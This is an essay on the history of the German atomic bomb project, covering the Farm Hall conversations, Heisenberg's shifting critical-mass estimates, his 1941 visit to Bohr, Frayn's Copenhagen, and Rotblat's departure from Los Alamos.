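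Most of the scientists did not believe the news that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When the others said no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and that some American dilettante was bluffing. Weizsäcker also doubted that uranium was involved. Harteck and Gerlach took the news more seriously and wondered whether the Americans had run a reactor long enough to extract a new element from it. Hahn called Heisenberg and his colleagues second-raters.

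The BBC broadcast the details at nine o'clock, and Rittner left the men alone. They soon argued about why Germany had failed. Korsching said that Germans could never have cooperated on such a scale because each of them had called the others' work unimportant. Gerlach shouted at Korsching not to contradict him. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men on the project.

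Heisenberg's remark about "moral courage" reads more naturally as an admission of a lack of nerve than as a confession of conscience. Bagge gave the likely reason later that night, when he said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, the physicists would have lost their heads. Nobody kept Heisenberg's original German for "moral courage", which might have settled what he meant.

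Weizsäcker then offered a different explanation. He believed the physicists had not built a bomb because they "didn't want to do it, on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Bagge later told Diebner in private that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd. He said it might be true of Weizsäcker himself, but not of all the physicists.

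Weizsäcker's explanation changed even within that evening. A little later he said they had all been convinced that a bomb could not be finished during the war, and then that with an earlier start they might have had one by the winter of 1944–45. He then repeated that they had not wanted to succeed, but added that even with American levels of effort they would certainly have failed, because the Allies would have smashed the factories. In private he complained to Wirtz that Gerlach and Diebner had sabotaged the work, which seems inconsistent with not having wanted it to succeed. Bernstein and Cassidy ask why, if he objected on principle, he had volunteered his idea for a new explosive to the army in 1940.

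Heisenberg was more guarded. He said that the scientists had not been "100% anxious to do it", and that even if they had been, the state trusted them so little that they would have struggled to get it approved. Bernstein and Cassidy reply that by 1942 the regime trusted him enough to let him travel abroad. Heisenberg also said that he had been sure a reactor was possible, had never thought they would make a bomb, and was "really glad that it was to be an engine and not a bomb". Weizsäcker replied that if Heisenberg had wanted a bomb, they would probably have put more work into separating isotopes, the different forms of uranium, and less into heavy water.

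That reply deserves more attention than the famous remark about principle because it concerns one man's influence on a particular technical choice. Bagge, who did not accept that conscience had held the scientists back, supported part of the reply. He complained to Diebner that the project had treated isotope separation as secondary and that he had built his own separation apparatus against Heisenberg's wishes. In his diary, which Physics Today quotes, he lamented that some of Germany's "best physicists" had done nothing to support such work. This is some of the best evidence at Farm Hall that scientists withheld effort. But Heisenberg told Hahn the same night that he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235, and that belief would have led him to neglect isotope separation whatever he felt about Hitler.

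The men felt very differently about having failed. Gerlach went to his room and sobbed. Rittner compared him to a defeated general. Hahn told Gerlach that he thanked God on his knees that they had not made a uranium bomb, and Gerlach asked what, then, they had been working for. Heisenberg told Hahn that, of them all, only Gerlach had truly hoped for a German victory. He added that they might have succeeded if they had cared only about Hitler winning, but that they had not wanted him to win.

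Bagge, Harteck, Wirtz and Weizsäcker stayed up after the others had gone to bed. When Weizsäcker said that even the scientists had thought a bomb impossible, Bagge reminded him of a meeting in Berlin in September 1939 where someone had asked whether they ought to do such a thing. Bothe had stood up and said that it must be done, and Hans Geiger had agreed. Weizsäcker protested that half of those present had been against it. Harteck thought that a third of those who understood the matter had spoken against it.

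Amand Lucas, in Europhysics News, takes Bagge's story as proof that the project set out to make explosives. The story does show that some leading members wanted to try, and that somebody raised the moral question in the first weeks of the war. It is weaker evidence about Heisenberg, because Bagge did not include him among the speakers.

### The Lesart

The next morning the men read the newspapers closely. Weizsäcker told Laue that they would need a long time to clear themselves in the eyes of their own countrymen. He then predicted history would record that the Germans had developed a workable reactor under Hitler, while the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war".

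Gottstein defends this as a remark about a paradox, made by a man who did not yet know that the Americans had reactors too. This defence excuses only part of the remark, because Weizsäcker knew that the German reactor had never sustained a chain reaction and so had no grounds for calling it workable. His contrast between peaceful Germans and ghastly Allies was also plainly a moral one.

On 8 August the group agreed on a written statement about their wartime work. All ten signed, though Lucas notes that Laue had reservations. The statement presented the project as work on a reactor and said that "it did not appear feasible at the time to produce a bomb" with Germany's technical resources. Physics Today stresses how much this differed from the conversations, but Weizsäcker and Heisenberg had both said something similar on the first evening. The statement did not mention the regrets and accusations,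 or Wirtz's opinion that everything would have worked if they had gone all out from 1939.

A technical explanation also suited the scientists because they worried about how both Germans and the Allies would judge them. Gerlach feared that people at home would accuse them of sabotaging everything, and Wirtz thought that a German court's inquiry into the failure would be very dangerous. But they could not comfortably admit to the Allies that they had tried hard. Weizsäcker's talk of principle is a little harder to dismiss as mere self-interest because refusing to arm Germany was not yet something to boast about at home.

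The best-known account of how the story took shape is a letter Laue wrote to the publisher Paul Rosbaud in April 1959. Laue wrote that the internees developed a *Lesart*, or version, in conversations at the table. In this version, German physicists had not wanted the bomb, either because they could not have finished it during the war or because they simply did not want it. Laue said that Weizsäcker led these discussions and Heisenberg was mostly silent. He added, "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view."

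Laue is a valuable witness because he had no uranium work of his own to defend, but he was writing fourteen years later and his letter does not quite fit the record. He placed the table talk after Heisenberg's lecture of 14 August, though Weizsäcker was already making the argument on the night of the 6th. Hahn's horror at the bomb was certainly an ethical point of view, and so was Weizsäcker's appeal to principle, sincere or not. Laue is more convincing when he says that the men arrived at their explanation together, after the event. The physicist Charles Frank, who wrote the introduction to the published transcripts, thought it "only human" that men who had given up work on a bomb should reinforce the decision with "a sense of virtue".

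Some of the scientists continued to revise their account of the project. When Bagge and Diebner published a history of it in 1957, they included extracts from Bagge's Farm Hall diary, edited to suggest that the Germans never thought seriously about building a bomb. In 1994 Bagge wrote that German physicists had "never discussed" building one during the war, although at Farm Hall he had described such a discussion to Weizsäcker. Weizsäcker said in 1993 that the transcripts confirmed everything he and his colleagues had told the public.

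### How much uranium a bomb needs

The conversations also bear on how much uranium-235 Heisenberg thought a bomb needed. At dinner on 6 August he said the Americans might have ten tons of slightly enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. When Hahn asked whether 30 kilograms would not be enough, Heisenberg said it would not go off. Hahn then asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that a bomb needed 50 kilograms and was now saying two tons. Heisenberg declined to commit himself, saying it might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms.

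After the nine o'clock news Hahn asked him again, in private. Heisenberg replied that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", and then tried to do so on the spot. He reasoned that each fission in pure uranium-235 releases two neutrons, which cause two more fissions, and so on. After 80 doublings there are 2⁸⁰ neutrons, or about 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. He took a neutron to travel about 6 centimetres between collisions, each time in a random direction. A random walk of this kind carries a particle, on average, a distance equal to the length of a step times the square root of the number of steps:

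6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

Heisenberg concluded that the lump of uranium needed a radius of 54 centimetres and would weigh about a ton. A sphere of that size weighs about 12 tonnes, so his arithmetic was also wrong.

Heisenberg's more serious mistake was to calculate how large a lump must be for a typical line of neutrons to stay inside it for all 80 generations, which a chain reaction does not require. If each fission releases two neutrons, nearly half of them can escape and the number inside will still grow. In the terms of Heisenberg's own 1942 comparison, a country's population grows as long as births outnumber deaths and departures, even if many families eventually emigrate. The critical radius depends on the balance within one generation, so it is comparable to one or two steps of the walk. The number of doublings determines how much energy the bomb releases before it blows itself apart. By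 Heisenberg's method, a more powerful explosion would need a larger critical mass, but critical mass depends on the material and its surroundings, not on the size of the explosion.

On 14 August Heisenberg lectured to the other internees and correctly treated the problem as a balance between the neutrons that fission produces and those that escape. He found a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres, which corresponds to a little under 20 kilograms, though Bernstein gives Heisenberg's result as 16 kilograms. A bare sphere needs over 50 kilograms, but Heisenberg had included a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons, which reduces the mass needed.

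His estimate had thus fallen from about a ton to less than 20 kilograms in eight days. The dispute over what this means turns on some earlier figures, most of which Meyer and Schwarz collected:

| When | Figure connected with Heisenberg | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 50 kg | Hahn's remark at dinner, 6 August 1945 |
| Probably November 1941 | "A few kilograms" | Memoirs of the physicist Manfred von Ardenne |
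| February 1942 | 10–100 kg | Unsigned report to Army Ordnance |
| June 1942 | The size of a pineapple | Postwar recollections |
| 6 August 1945, at dinner | Two tons, then 50 to 5,000 kg | British transcript |
| 6 August 1945, later | "About a ton" (54 cm radius) | British transcript |
| 14 August 1945 | Under 20 kg (6.2 cm radius) | Text of his lecture |

Heisenberg reportedly compared the bomb to a pineapple when Field Marshal Milch asked how big it would have to be to destroy a city like London. Bagge remembered a football instead. The army report's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms would make a uranium sphere about 10 to 22 centimetres across, so either object fits. But both recollections were recorded after everyone knew that the bomb's core was small. Hahn's remark is much better evidence, because he blurted it out while the others still thought the news was a bluff. The army report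 dates from the war, but it does not show how the estimate was reached. Walker attributes the estimate to Heisenberg, while Bernstein thought in 1992 that somebody else must have made it and that Heisenberg seemed unaware of it.

### What Heisenberg knew

Rose believed that Heisenberg had made the random-walk mistake by 1940 and was still making it in 1945. Heisenberg produced the argument for Hahn easily, which gives this some support. But no wartime document in this dispute contains the calculation, and Meyer and Schwarz refuted Rose's attempt to trace it to the report of December 1939. Rose must also explain away the 50 kilograms that Hahn remembered. Heisenberg's talk with Hahn sounds more like improvisation than an old conviction. Minutes before he arrived at a ton, he had estimated that the Americans could separate 30 kilograms a year and agreed that they would need that much.

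Even if Rose were right about Heisenberg, the mistake could not explain why the army lost interest, because the army had been told that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of fissile material. That estimate was closer to the truth than the 600 grams Frisch and Peierls calculated in 1940, which convinced the British that a bomb was practicable.

By contrast, Powers's claim that Heisenberg kept the real figure from the authorities requires Heisenberg to have known it. But the evidence that he knew a small figure is also evidence that he disclosed it. If the estimate in the army report was his, he had given it to the army, and if the pineapple story is true, he had told a field marshal in front of Speer. He also had little reason to keep pretending on the night of 6 August, since the Americans had already used the bomb and he was alone with Hahn, who was thankful that Germany had failed. Bernstein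 and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he was still hiding a deeper understanding.

Meyer and Schwarz suggest two motives for the large figures. They argue that at dinner Heisenberg still hoped to bargain with the Allies over German research and did not want to reveal anything to possible listeners. This is conceivable, since Rittner seems to have gone down to dinner with the scientists. But it is hard to reconcile with Heisenberg's laughter about microphones, and it does not explain the second conversation, when he knew that the Americans had a bomb. For that conversation, they propose that he was simplifying for Hahn, a chemist. But Hahn had just asked how much uranium a bomb needs, and a simplification that gives far too much would not have helped him. The correct idea, that some neutrons may escape as long as enough remain, is also easier to explain than a random walk, and Heisenberg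 had just told Hahn that he had never done the calculation.

Gottstein prefers the simpler explanation that Heisenberg had once made a rough estimate and then forgot it during three years of work on reactors, cosmic rays and philosophy. Meyer thought no physicist could forget such an important quantity, but forgetting it seems less surprising if Heisenberg had never derived the figure and had no plans to use it.

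Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, argued in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945 and so could not have been working on atomic bombs during the war. Popp and colleagues agree that the ignorance was real, and reject Walker's description of it as "temporary confusion". Bethe's inference is sound as far as bomb design goes, because nobody can design a bomb without knowing the critical mass, but it does not explain why Heisenberg left the problem alone. According to Gottstein, Bethe wondered whether Heisenberg had not wanted to know.

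McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, attributes Heisenberg's quick correction to his earlier reactor work. This is a better explanation than that he had known the answer all along. McCauley found that the formula in the August lecture is identical to the one Heisenberg had derived for a reactor in 1939, and that it matches the one Robert Serber taught to new arrivals at Los Alamos in 1943. In 1939 Heisenberg had misinterpreted the fact that the critical radius in his formula does not depend on the neutron source. At Farm Hall he recalled the old theory and applied it to a bomb, which would not have taken a physicist of his ability very long.

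Heisenberg still lacked good data. McCauley notes that he knew only to within a factor of five how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, which by itself makes the critical mass uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That may be why the army's estimate was so wide. But he could have made a useful rough calculation at any time after 1939. The announcement of a bomb he had thought impossible prompted him to do it, and it took him about a week.

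## Testimony about Copenhagen and messages to the Allies

Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in September 1941 might fill a gap in the evidence by showing how he felt about a bomb almost four years before Hiroshima. He and Weizsäcker spent a week in German-occupied Copenhagen, during which Heisenberg told Bohr in private that atomic bombs were possible. Nobody else heard the conversation, and neither man wrote a detailed account of it until 1957, by which time Heisenberg had been defending his war record for a decade.

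### Heisenberg's letter to his wife

The earliest account of the visit is a letter Heisenberg wrote to his wife, Elisabeth, on three of his nights there. Her estate released it in June 2003, and Powers introduced a translation in The New York Review of Books that August.

The letter does not mention uranium. Heisenberg had permission to travel because he was lecturing at the German cultural institute, which Bohr's colleagues boycotted. He spent three evenings with Bohr. On the first, the two sat alone for a long time. On the second, the talk turned to politics, and Heisenberg wrote that "it naturally and automatically became my assigned part to defend our system". On the third, which Heisenberg called "especially nice", Bohr read aloud and Heisenberg played a Mozart sonata.

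The later stories are much darker. Gottstein (2001), in *Heisenberg's Message to Bohr*, wrote that Heisenberg came back from the crucial talk with Bohr in despair, and Bohr's friends remembered Bohr's anger. Powers infers from the letter that the breach was not immediate. That seems right, unless the talk about bombs took place on the last evening, which Heisenberg's cheerful tone makes unlikely. His silence about that talk means little, because he could hardly put military secrets in a letter and he promised to tell Elisabeth everything at home.

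He also misjudged the mood in Denmark. He was amazed that there was so much "hatred or fear" when the Danes were "living totally unrestricted".

### Two memories of one conversation

In January 1957 Heisenberg described the conversation to Jungk, who had asked him about it while preparing the English edition of his book. Heisenberg remembered talking with Bohr on an evening walk. He wrote that German agents were watching Bohr, so he spoke in allusions to avoid putting his own life in immediate danger. He asked whether physicists were right to work on uranium in wartime. Bohr asked whether he really believed that fission could be used for weapons. Heisenberg said that it could in principle, but only with a "terrific technical effort" that one could hope would not succeed during the war. Bohr was so shocked that he took this to mean Germany had made great progress. Heisenberg then asked whether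 all physicists might agree not to attempt a bomb, and Bohr thought this was hopeless.

Heisenberg hedged this account heavily, warning that his memory might deceive him. He dated the visit to about the end of October, a month too late. He also saw that his question about an agreement was awkward, because America had a far better chance of building a bomb than Germany did. To exaggerate the point, he said, a mutual halt would have been "a proposition in favor of Hitler".

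Jungk printed only an extract of the account Heisenberg had sent him. Gottstein (2002), in *New insights?*, complains that Jungk kept just the laudatory part, and the playwright Michael Frayn noted in The New York Review of Books in March 2002 that Jungk left out the question about an agreement. Bohr therefore read a more confident account than Heisenberg's original.

Bohr read Heisenberg's account in the 1957 Danish edition of Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* and drafted a reply, which his family found in his copy of the book after his death. "I am greatly amazed to see how much your memory has deceived you," he wrote, in the translation that Rollins College reproduces. He remembered Heisenberg and Weizsäcker telling people at his institute that Germany would win and that it was foolish to refuse German offers of cooperation. In Bohr's own room, Heisenberg had given him "the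 firm impression that, under your leadership, everything was being done" to develop atomic weapons. Bohr said he had listened in silence because they represented opposing sides in a war.

Bohr kept redrafting the letter until he died in 1962, and never sent it. In later versions he offered Heisenberg an excuse, suggesting that he might have forgotten what he once thought as he lost faith in victory. He also wanted to know who had authorised Heisenberg to tell him a military secret. Finn Aaserud, director of the Niels Bohr Archive, urged caution about these papers in the archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*. Bohr wrote them at least sixteen years after the meeting, mostly in response to other people, and he too repeatedly got the date wrong.

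The two men agreed that Heisenberg had called a bomb possible and had let Bohr know that Germany was working on fission. They differed on most of the rest:

| | Heisenberg to Jungk, 1957 | Bohr's drafts, 1957–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An evening walk | Bohr's room at his institute |
| Prospects for a bomb | Possible, but with luck too difficult for this war | Possible, and perhaps decisive if the war lasted |
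| Moral doubts | Asked whether physicists should do such work in wartime | Gave no hint that German physicists were trying to prevent a bomb |
| A mutual halt | Asked whether all physicists could agree to one | Made no such proposal |
| Outcome of the war | Not mentioned | Germany would win, so the Danes should cooperate |
| Bohr's reaction | Shock that a bomb was possible | Alarm that Germany was racing to build one |

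Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002) argues that the accounts conflict. Bohr remembered Heisenberg remarking "how fortunate that would be for the position of science in Germany" if atomic weapons won the war, which is hard to read as a plea for restraint.

Gottstein thinks the accounts are compatible because the two men talked past each other. He worked under Heisenberg for many years and in 1969 asked him about the visit. In his version, Heisenberg began by saying that bombs were possible and meant to add that they would take so long that physicists still had time to influence events. Bohr saw him as a representative of the occupying power and broke off the conversation before he could say so. The remark about cooperation may have been a clumsy attempt to help, since Heisenberg knew of an anti-Nazi official at the German legation and seems to have suggested that Bohr turn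 to him if he was ever in trouble.

This explains a good deal, but it does not fit Heisenberg's 1957 letter to Jungk. Gottstein writes that Heisenberg never had a chance to ask about an agreement, but Heisenberg said in the letter that he had asked and that Bohr had answered. In his 1969 memoirs, he said instead that Bohr was too horrified to follow the rest of his remarks. The accounts can be reconciled only by preferring Heisenberg's later version to his earlier one. Gottstein also misreads Bohr's statement that his "cautious attitude" kept the conversation brief as an admission that he had stopped listening.

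The 1941 letter supports Bohr's account of the politics. It shows that Heisenberg defended Germany at Bohr's house, which he left out of his account to Jungk. Bohr also remembered Heisenberg and Weizsäcker advising Danes in general to cooperate, which a tip about one friendly official would not explain.

Bohr is less reliable about his own reaction. He insisted that he could not have been shocked to hear that a bomb was possible, because he had long known it. But Frayn points out that Bohr had thought a bomb impracticable and that, according to Bohr's colleague Stefan Rozental, he reworked his calculations after the visit. If Heisenberg said that everything was being done to develop atomic weapons, he was greatly exaggerating what was then a small research project.

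The only evidence that Heisenberg raised moral doubts comes from postwar accounts by him and people close to him. He plausibly did raise them, but he could have questioned whether the work was right without refusing to do it.

### Why Heisenberg went

Elisabeth Heisenberg wrote in a memoir almost forty years after the meeting that her husband wanted to signal that Germany "neither would nor could build a bomb". Bohr understood nearly the opposite. She wrote that her husband hoped the message would lead the Americans to give up their own bomb, and that nobody would ever drop one on Germany.

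In The New York Review of Books, Rose called the trip "an intelligence foray" in October 2000, and the mathematician Peter Lax supported this view in November 2003, using research by Arnold Kramish. According to Kramish, a Swedish newspaper had reported that the United States was developing a uranium bomb, and Weizsäcker passed the news to German military intelligence on 4 September 1941. Within two weeks he and Heisenberg were in Copenhagen. Powers replied that Kramish had given no date for the article and no source for the letters, and that an official mission should have left traces in the German files.

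The timing suggests that Heisenberg may have been spying, but Bohr was a poor source of intelligence. His son Aage, also a physicist, wrote that the occupation had cut them off completely from Allied work on atomic energy. Frayn thinks Heisenberg would have had to be "insanely incurious" not to look for hints anyway. He adds that someone deciding whether to work on a bomb would naturally want to know whether the enemy was building one, so looking for hints does not mean that Heisenberg had no scruples.

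However, Heisenberg was not fully open with Bohr. Bernstein pointed out in the same exchange that Heisenberg cannot have told Bohr about plutonium, because Bohr still did not know about it when he reached England in 1943. Plutonium was the main reason Heisenberg's group had come to think a bomb feasible, so Bohr heard their alarming conclusion without the argument for it. Heisenberg may have withheld this because he was afraid of committing treason or did not want to help the other side.

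Powers considers Heisenberg's later conduct the best guide to his purpose, especially his discouraging advice to Speer, though the army had already given up the project by then. Hans-Peter Dürr, who worked with Heisenberg after the war, had the simplest suggestion. He thought Heisenberg had just wanted to talk to an old friend and had expected Bohr to understand his hints as he used to.

### Frayn's *Copenhagen*

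Frayn's play *Copenhagen* opened in London in 1998 and in New York in 2000. Its three characters, Heisenberg, Bohr and Bohr's wife Margrethe, are dead and still trying to work out why Heisenberg came. He arrives at the Bohrs' door three times. The characters consider whether he wanted to borrow Bohr's cyclotron, learn about an Allied bomb, recruit Bohr, show off to him, or persuade him that physicists on both sides could stop the work together.

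Towards the end of Michael Frayn's play Copenhagen, the characters imagine that Bohr controls his anger and asks Heisenberg why he is so sure that a uranium bomb would be too difficult. Heisenberg realises that he has never done the calculation. When he begins to do it, the roar of an explosion shakes the theatre, as Powers described in The New York Review of Books in May 2000. The scene works well as drama, but it gives the calculation too much weight, since the German army already had a roughly correct estimate and still did not pursue a bomb.

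Frayn first learned of the visit from Powers's book. He agreed with Powers that the German physicists showed "a fatal lack of zeal", but he did not accept that Heisenberg had worked out the critical mass and hidden it. Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science at Harvard, thought Frayn's play was largely built on that idea. Frayn replied, plainly correctly, that about thirty-five speeches concern Heisenberg's failure to attempt the calculation.

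Rose objected more broadly, accusing the play of "subtle revisionism". Barfield (2004) recounts in *Dark matter* that he thought it "simply monstrous" to imply a moral symmetry between Bohr and Heisenberg. Some of the offence came from a speech in which Heisenberg imagines a "strange new quantum ethics" that would judge people only by the observable effects of their actions. Under it, both he and an SS man who spared him in exchange for a packet of cigarettes would have a place in heaven. Frayn answered that the speech was ironic.

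Other critics wanted more about Nazi crimes and about Heisenberg's visits to other occupied countries. Frayn thought audiences already understood that the regime was evil, but accepted that he should perhaps have mentioned the other visits and had Heisenberg openly defend the war in the east. Barfield, a literary critic, blames part of the quarrel on the play's postscript, which grew from 19 to 54 pages. Frayn encouraged historians to judge the play as history by using the postscript to discuss the historical evidence, praise Powers and criticise Rose's tone.

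The quarrel also led to the publication of Bohr's drafts. *Secret letters cast light on Copenhagen* (Durrani, 2001) reports that Bohr's son Hans had shown one to Holton in 1985. Holton revealed its existence at a symposium on the play in New York in March 2000. The Bohr family had planned to keep the papers closed until 2012, but released all eleven documents in February 2002 after speculation about them grew. Frayn recalled Holton promising that the letter would entirely change our view of the meeting, but it mostly showed how angry Bohr had been.

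### What the Allies heard

Some evidence of reluctance does date from the war. Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist who had lost his post at Breslau in 1933, reached the United States in April 1941 with a message from Fritz Houtermans, a colleague in Berlin. Powers found a handwritten note that relayed the message to American officials. According to the note, many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, who "tries to delay the work as much as possible" because he feared "the catastrophic results of a success".

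This is Powers's best evidence. In April 1941 Germany was winning the war, and nobody yet needed an excuse for having failed to build a bomb. Houtermans was also in a position to hear things. Laue and Weizsäcker had helped him find work that January at Manfred von Ardenne's private laboratory, as *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024) recounts.

But the note repeated Reiche's account of what Houtermans had told him, and it gave no example of anything Heisenberg had delayed. Houtermans did not belong to Heisenberg's group. His own conduct was mixed, since in August 1941 he wrote a report for Ardenne's laboratory that discussed the possibility of a bomb. The message shows that a well-connected physicist believed Heisenberg was holding back, but it is much weaker evidence that he was, particularly as Heisenberg recommended plutonium to officials ten months later.

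Powers cites two other reports. In the summer of 1939 Paul Rosbaud, who spied for Britain, said that German physicists had "refused to cooperate" on a bomb. He said this before the army called up Heisenberg, so it cannot describe Heisenberg's wartime work. In May 1943 Erwin Respondek reported that the Kaiser Wilhelm group in Berlin had "purposely raised 'difficulties'". Powers admits that all these informants might have been misled, but his complaint that Rose did not address the Reiche message in their exchange is fair.

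The message gave the Americans no good reason to slow down. They could not check it, and according to the same message, Germany was working hard on a bomb. Even if Heisenberg was delaying the work, his superiors might overrule or replace him. The physicists at Los Alamos later felt that they were, in Gottstein's words, "in a race with Heisenberg".

Bohr could not reassure the Allies, because he had heard no reluctance from Heisenberg. Bohr escaped to Sweden in the autumn of 1943, went on to Britain and reached Los Alamos that December, where his reports of Heisenberg's progress alarmed officials. He also produced a drawing. Rose believes it showed a reactor meant to explode and that Heisenberg had discussed this with Bohr in Copenhagen. Powers says the Los Alamos scientists recognised it as an ordinary reactor. Aage Bohr denied that Heisenberg had drawn or discussed a reactor.

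In one of his last drafts, Bohr wrote that intelligence reports had made it "quite clear" in 1943 that Germany could not build a bomb before the war ended. Gottstein observes that these reports had no effect on the Manhattan Project. They may not have reached most of the people working on it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944, often talked with Bohr in the mornings but still did not know that the Germans had given up.

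### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat started work on a bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared that Hitler would get one first. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that they could deter Hitler from using his. When he saw the size of the American effort, he doubted that Germany could match it. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If Groves meant this, news about Germany would not have stopped the project.

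Rotblat decided to leave when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. In The New York Review of Books in November 2005, Bernstein, who had corresponded with Rotblat, linked this news to documents that the Alsos mission had captured in Strasbourg. But in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat was certain that Chadwick had told him in October 1944, before Alsos had that evidence.

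Bernstein knew of no other scientist who left for this reason. A panellist in Engineering & Science's *The Copenhagen Interpretation* noted that Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, had refused to join the project. Rotblat found that most of his colleagues had no moral qualms about staying. Among those who had qualms, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers.

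Rotblat's refusal is far better documented than anything Heisenberg may have done. He told his superior why he wanted to leave, and then left. Refusing was also much safer in Los Alamos than in Nazi Germany, though not entirely safe. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the file was largely invented, but they forbade him to tell anyone his reasons for leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning why he was leaving.
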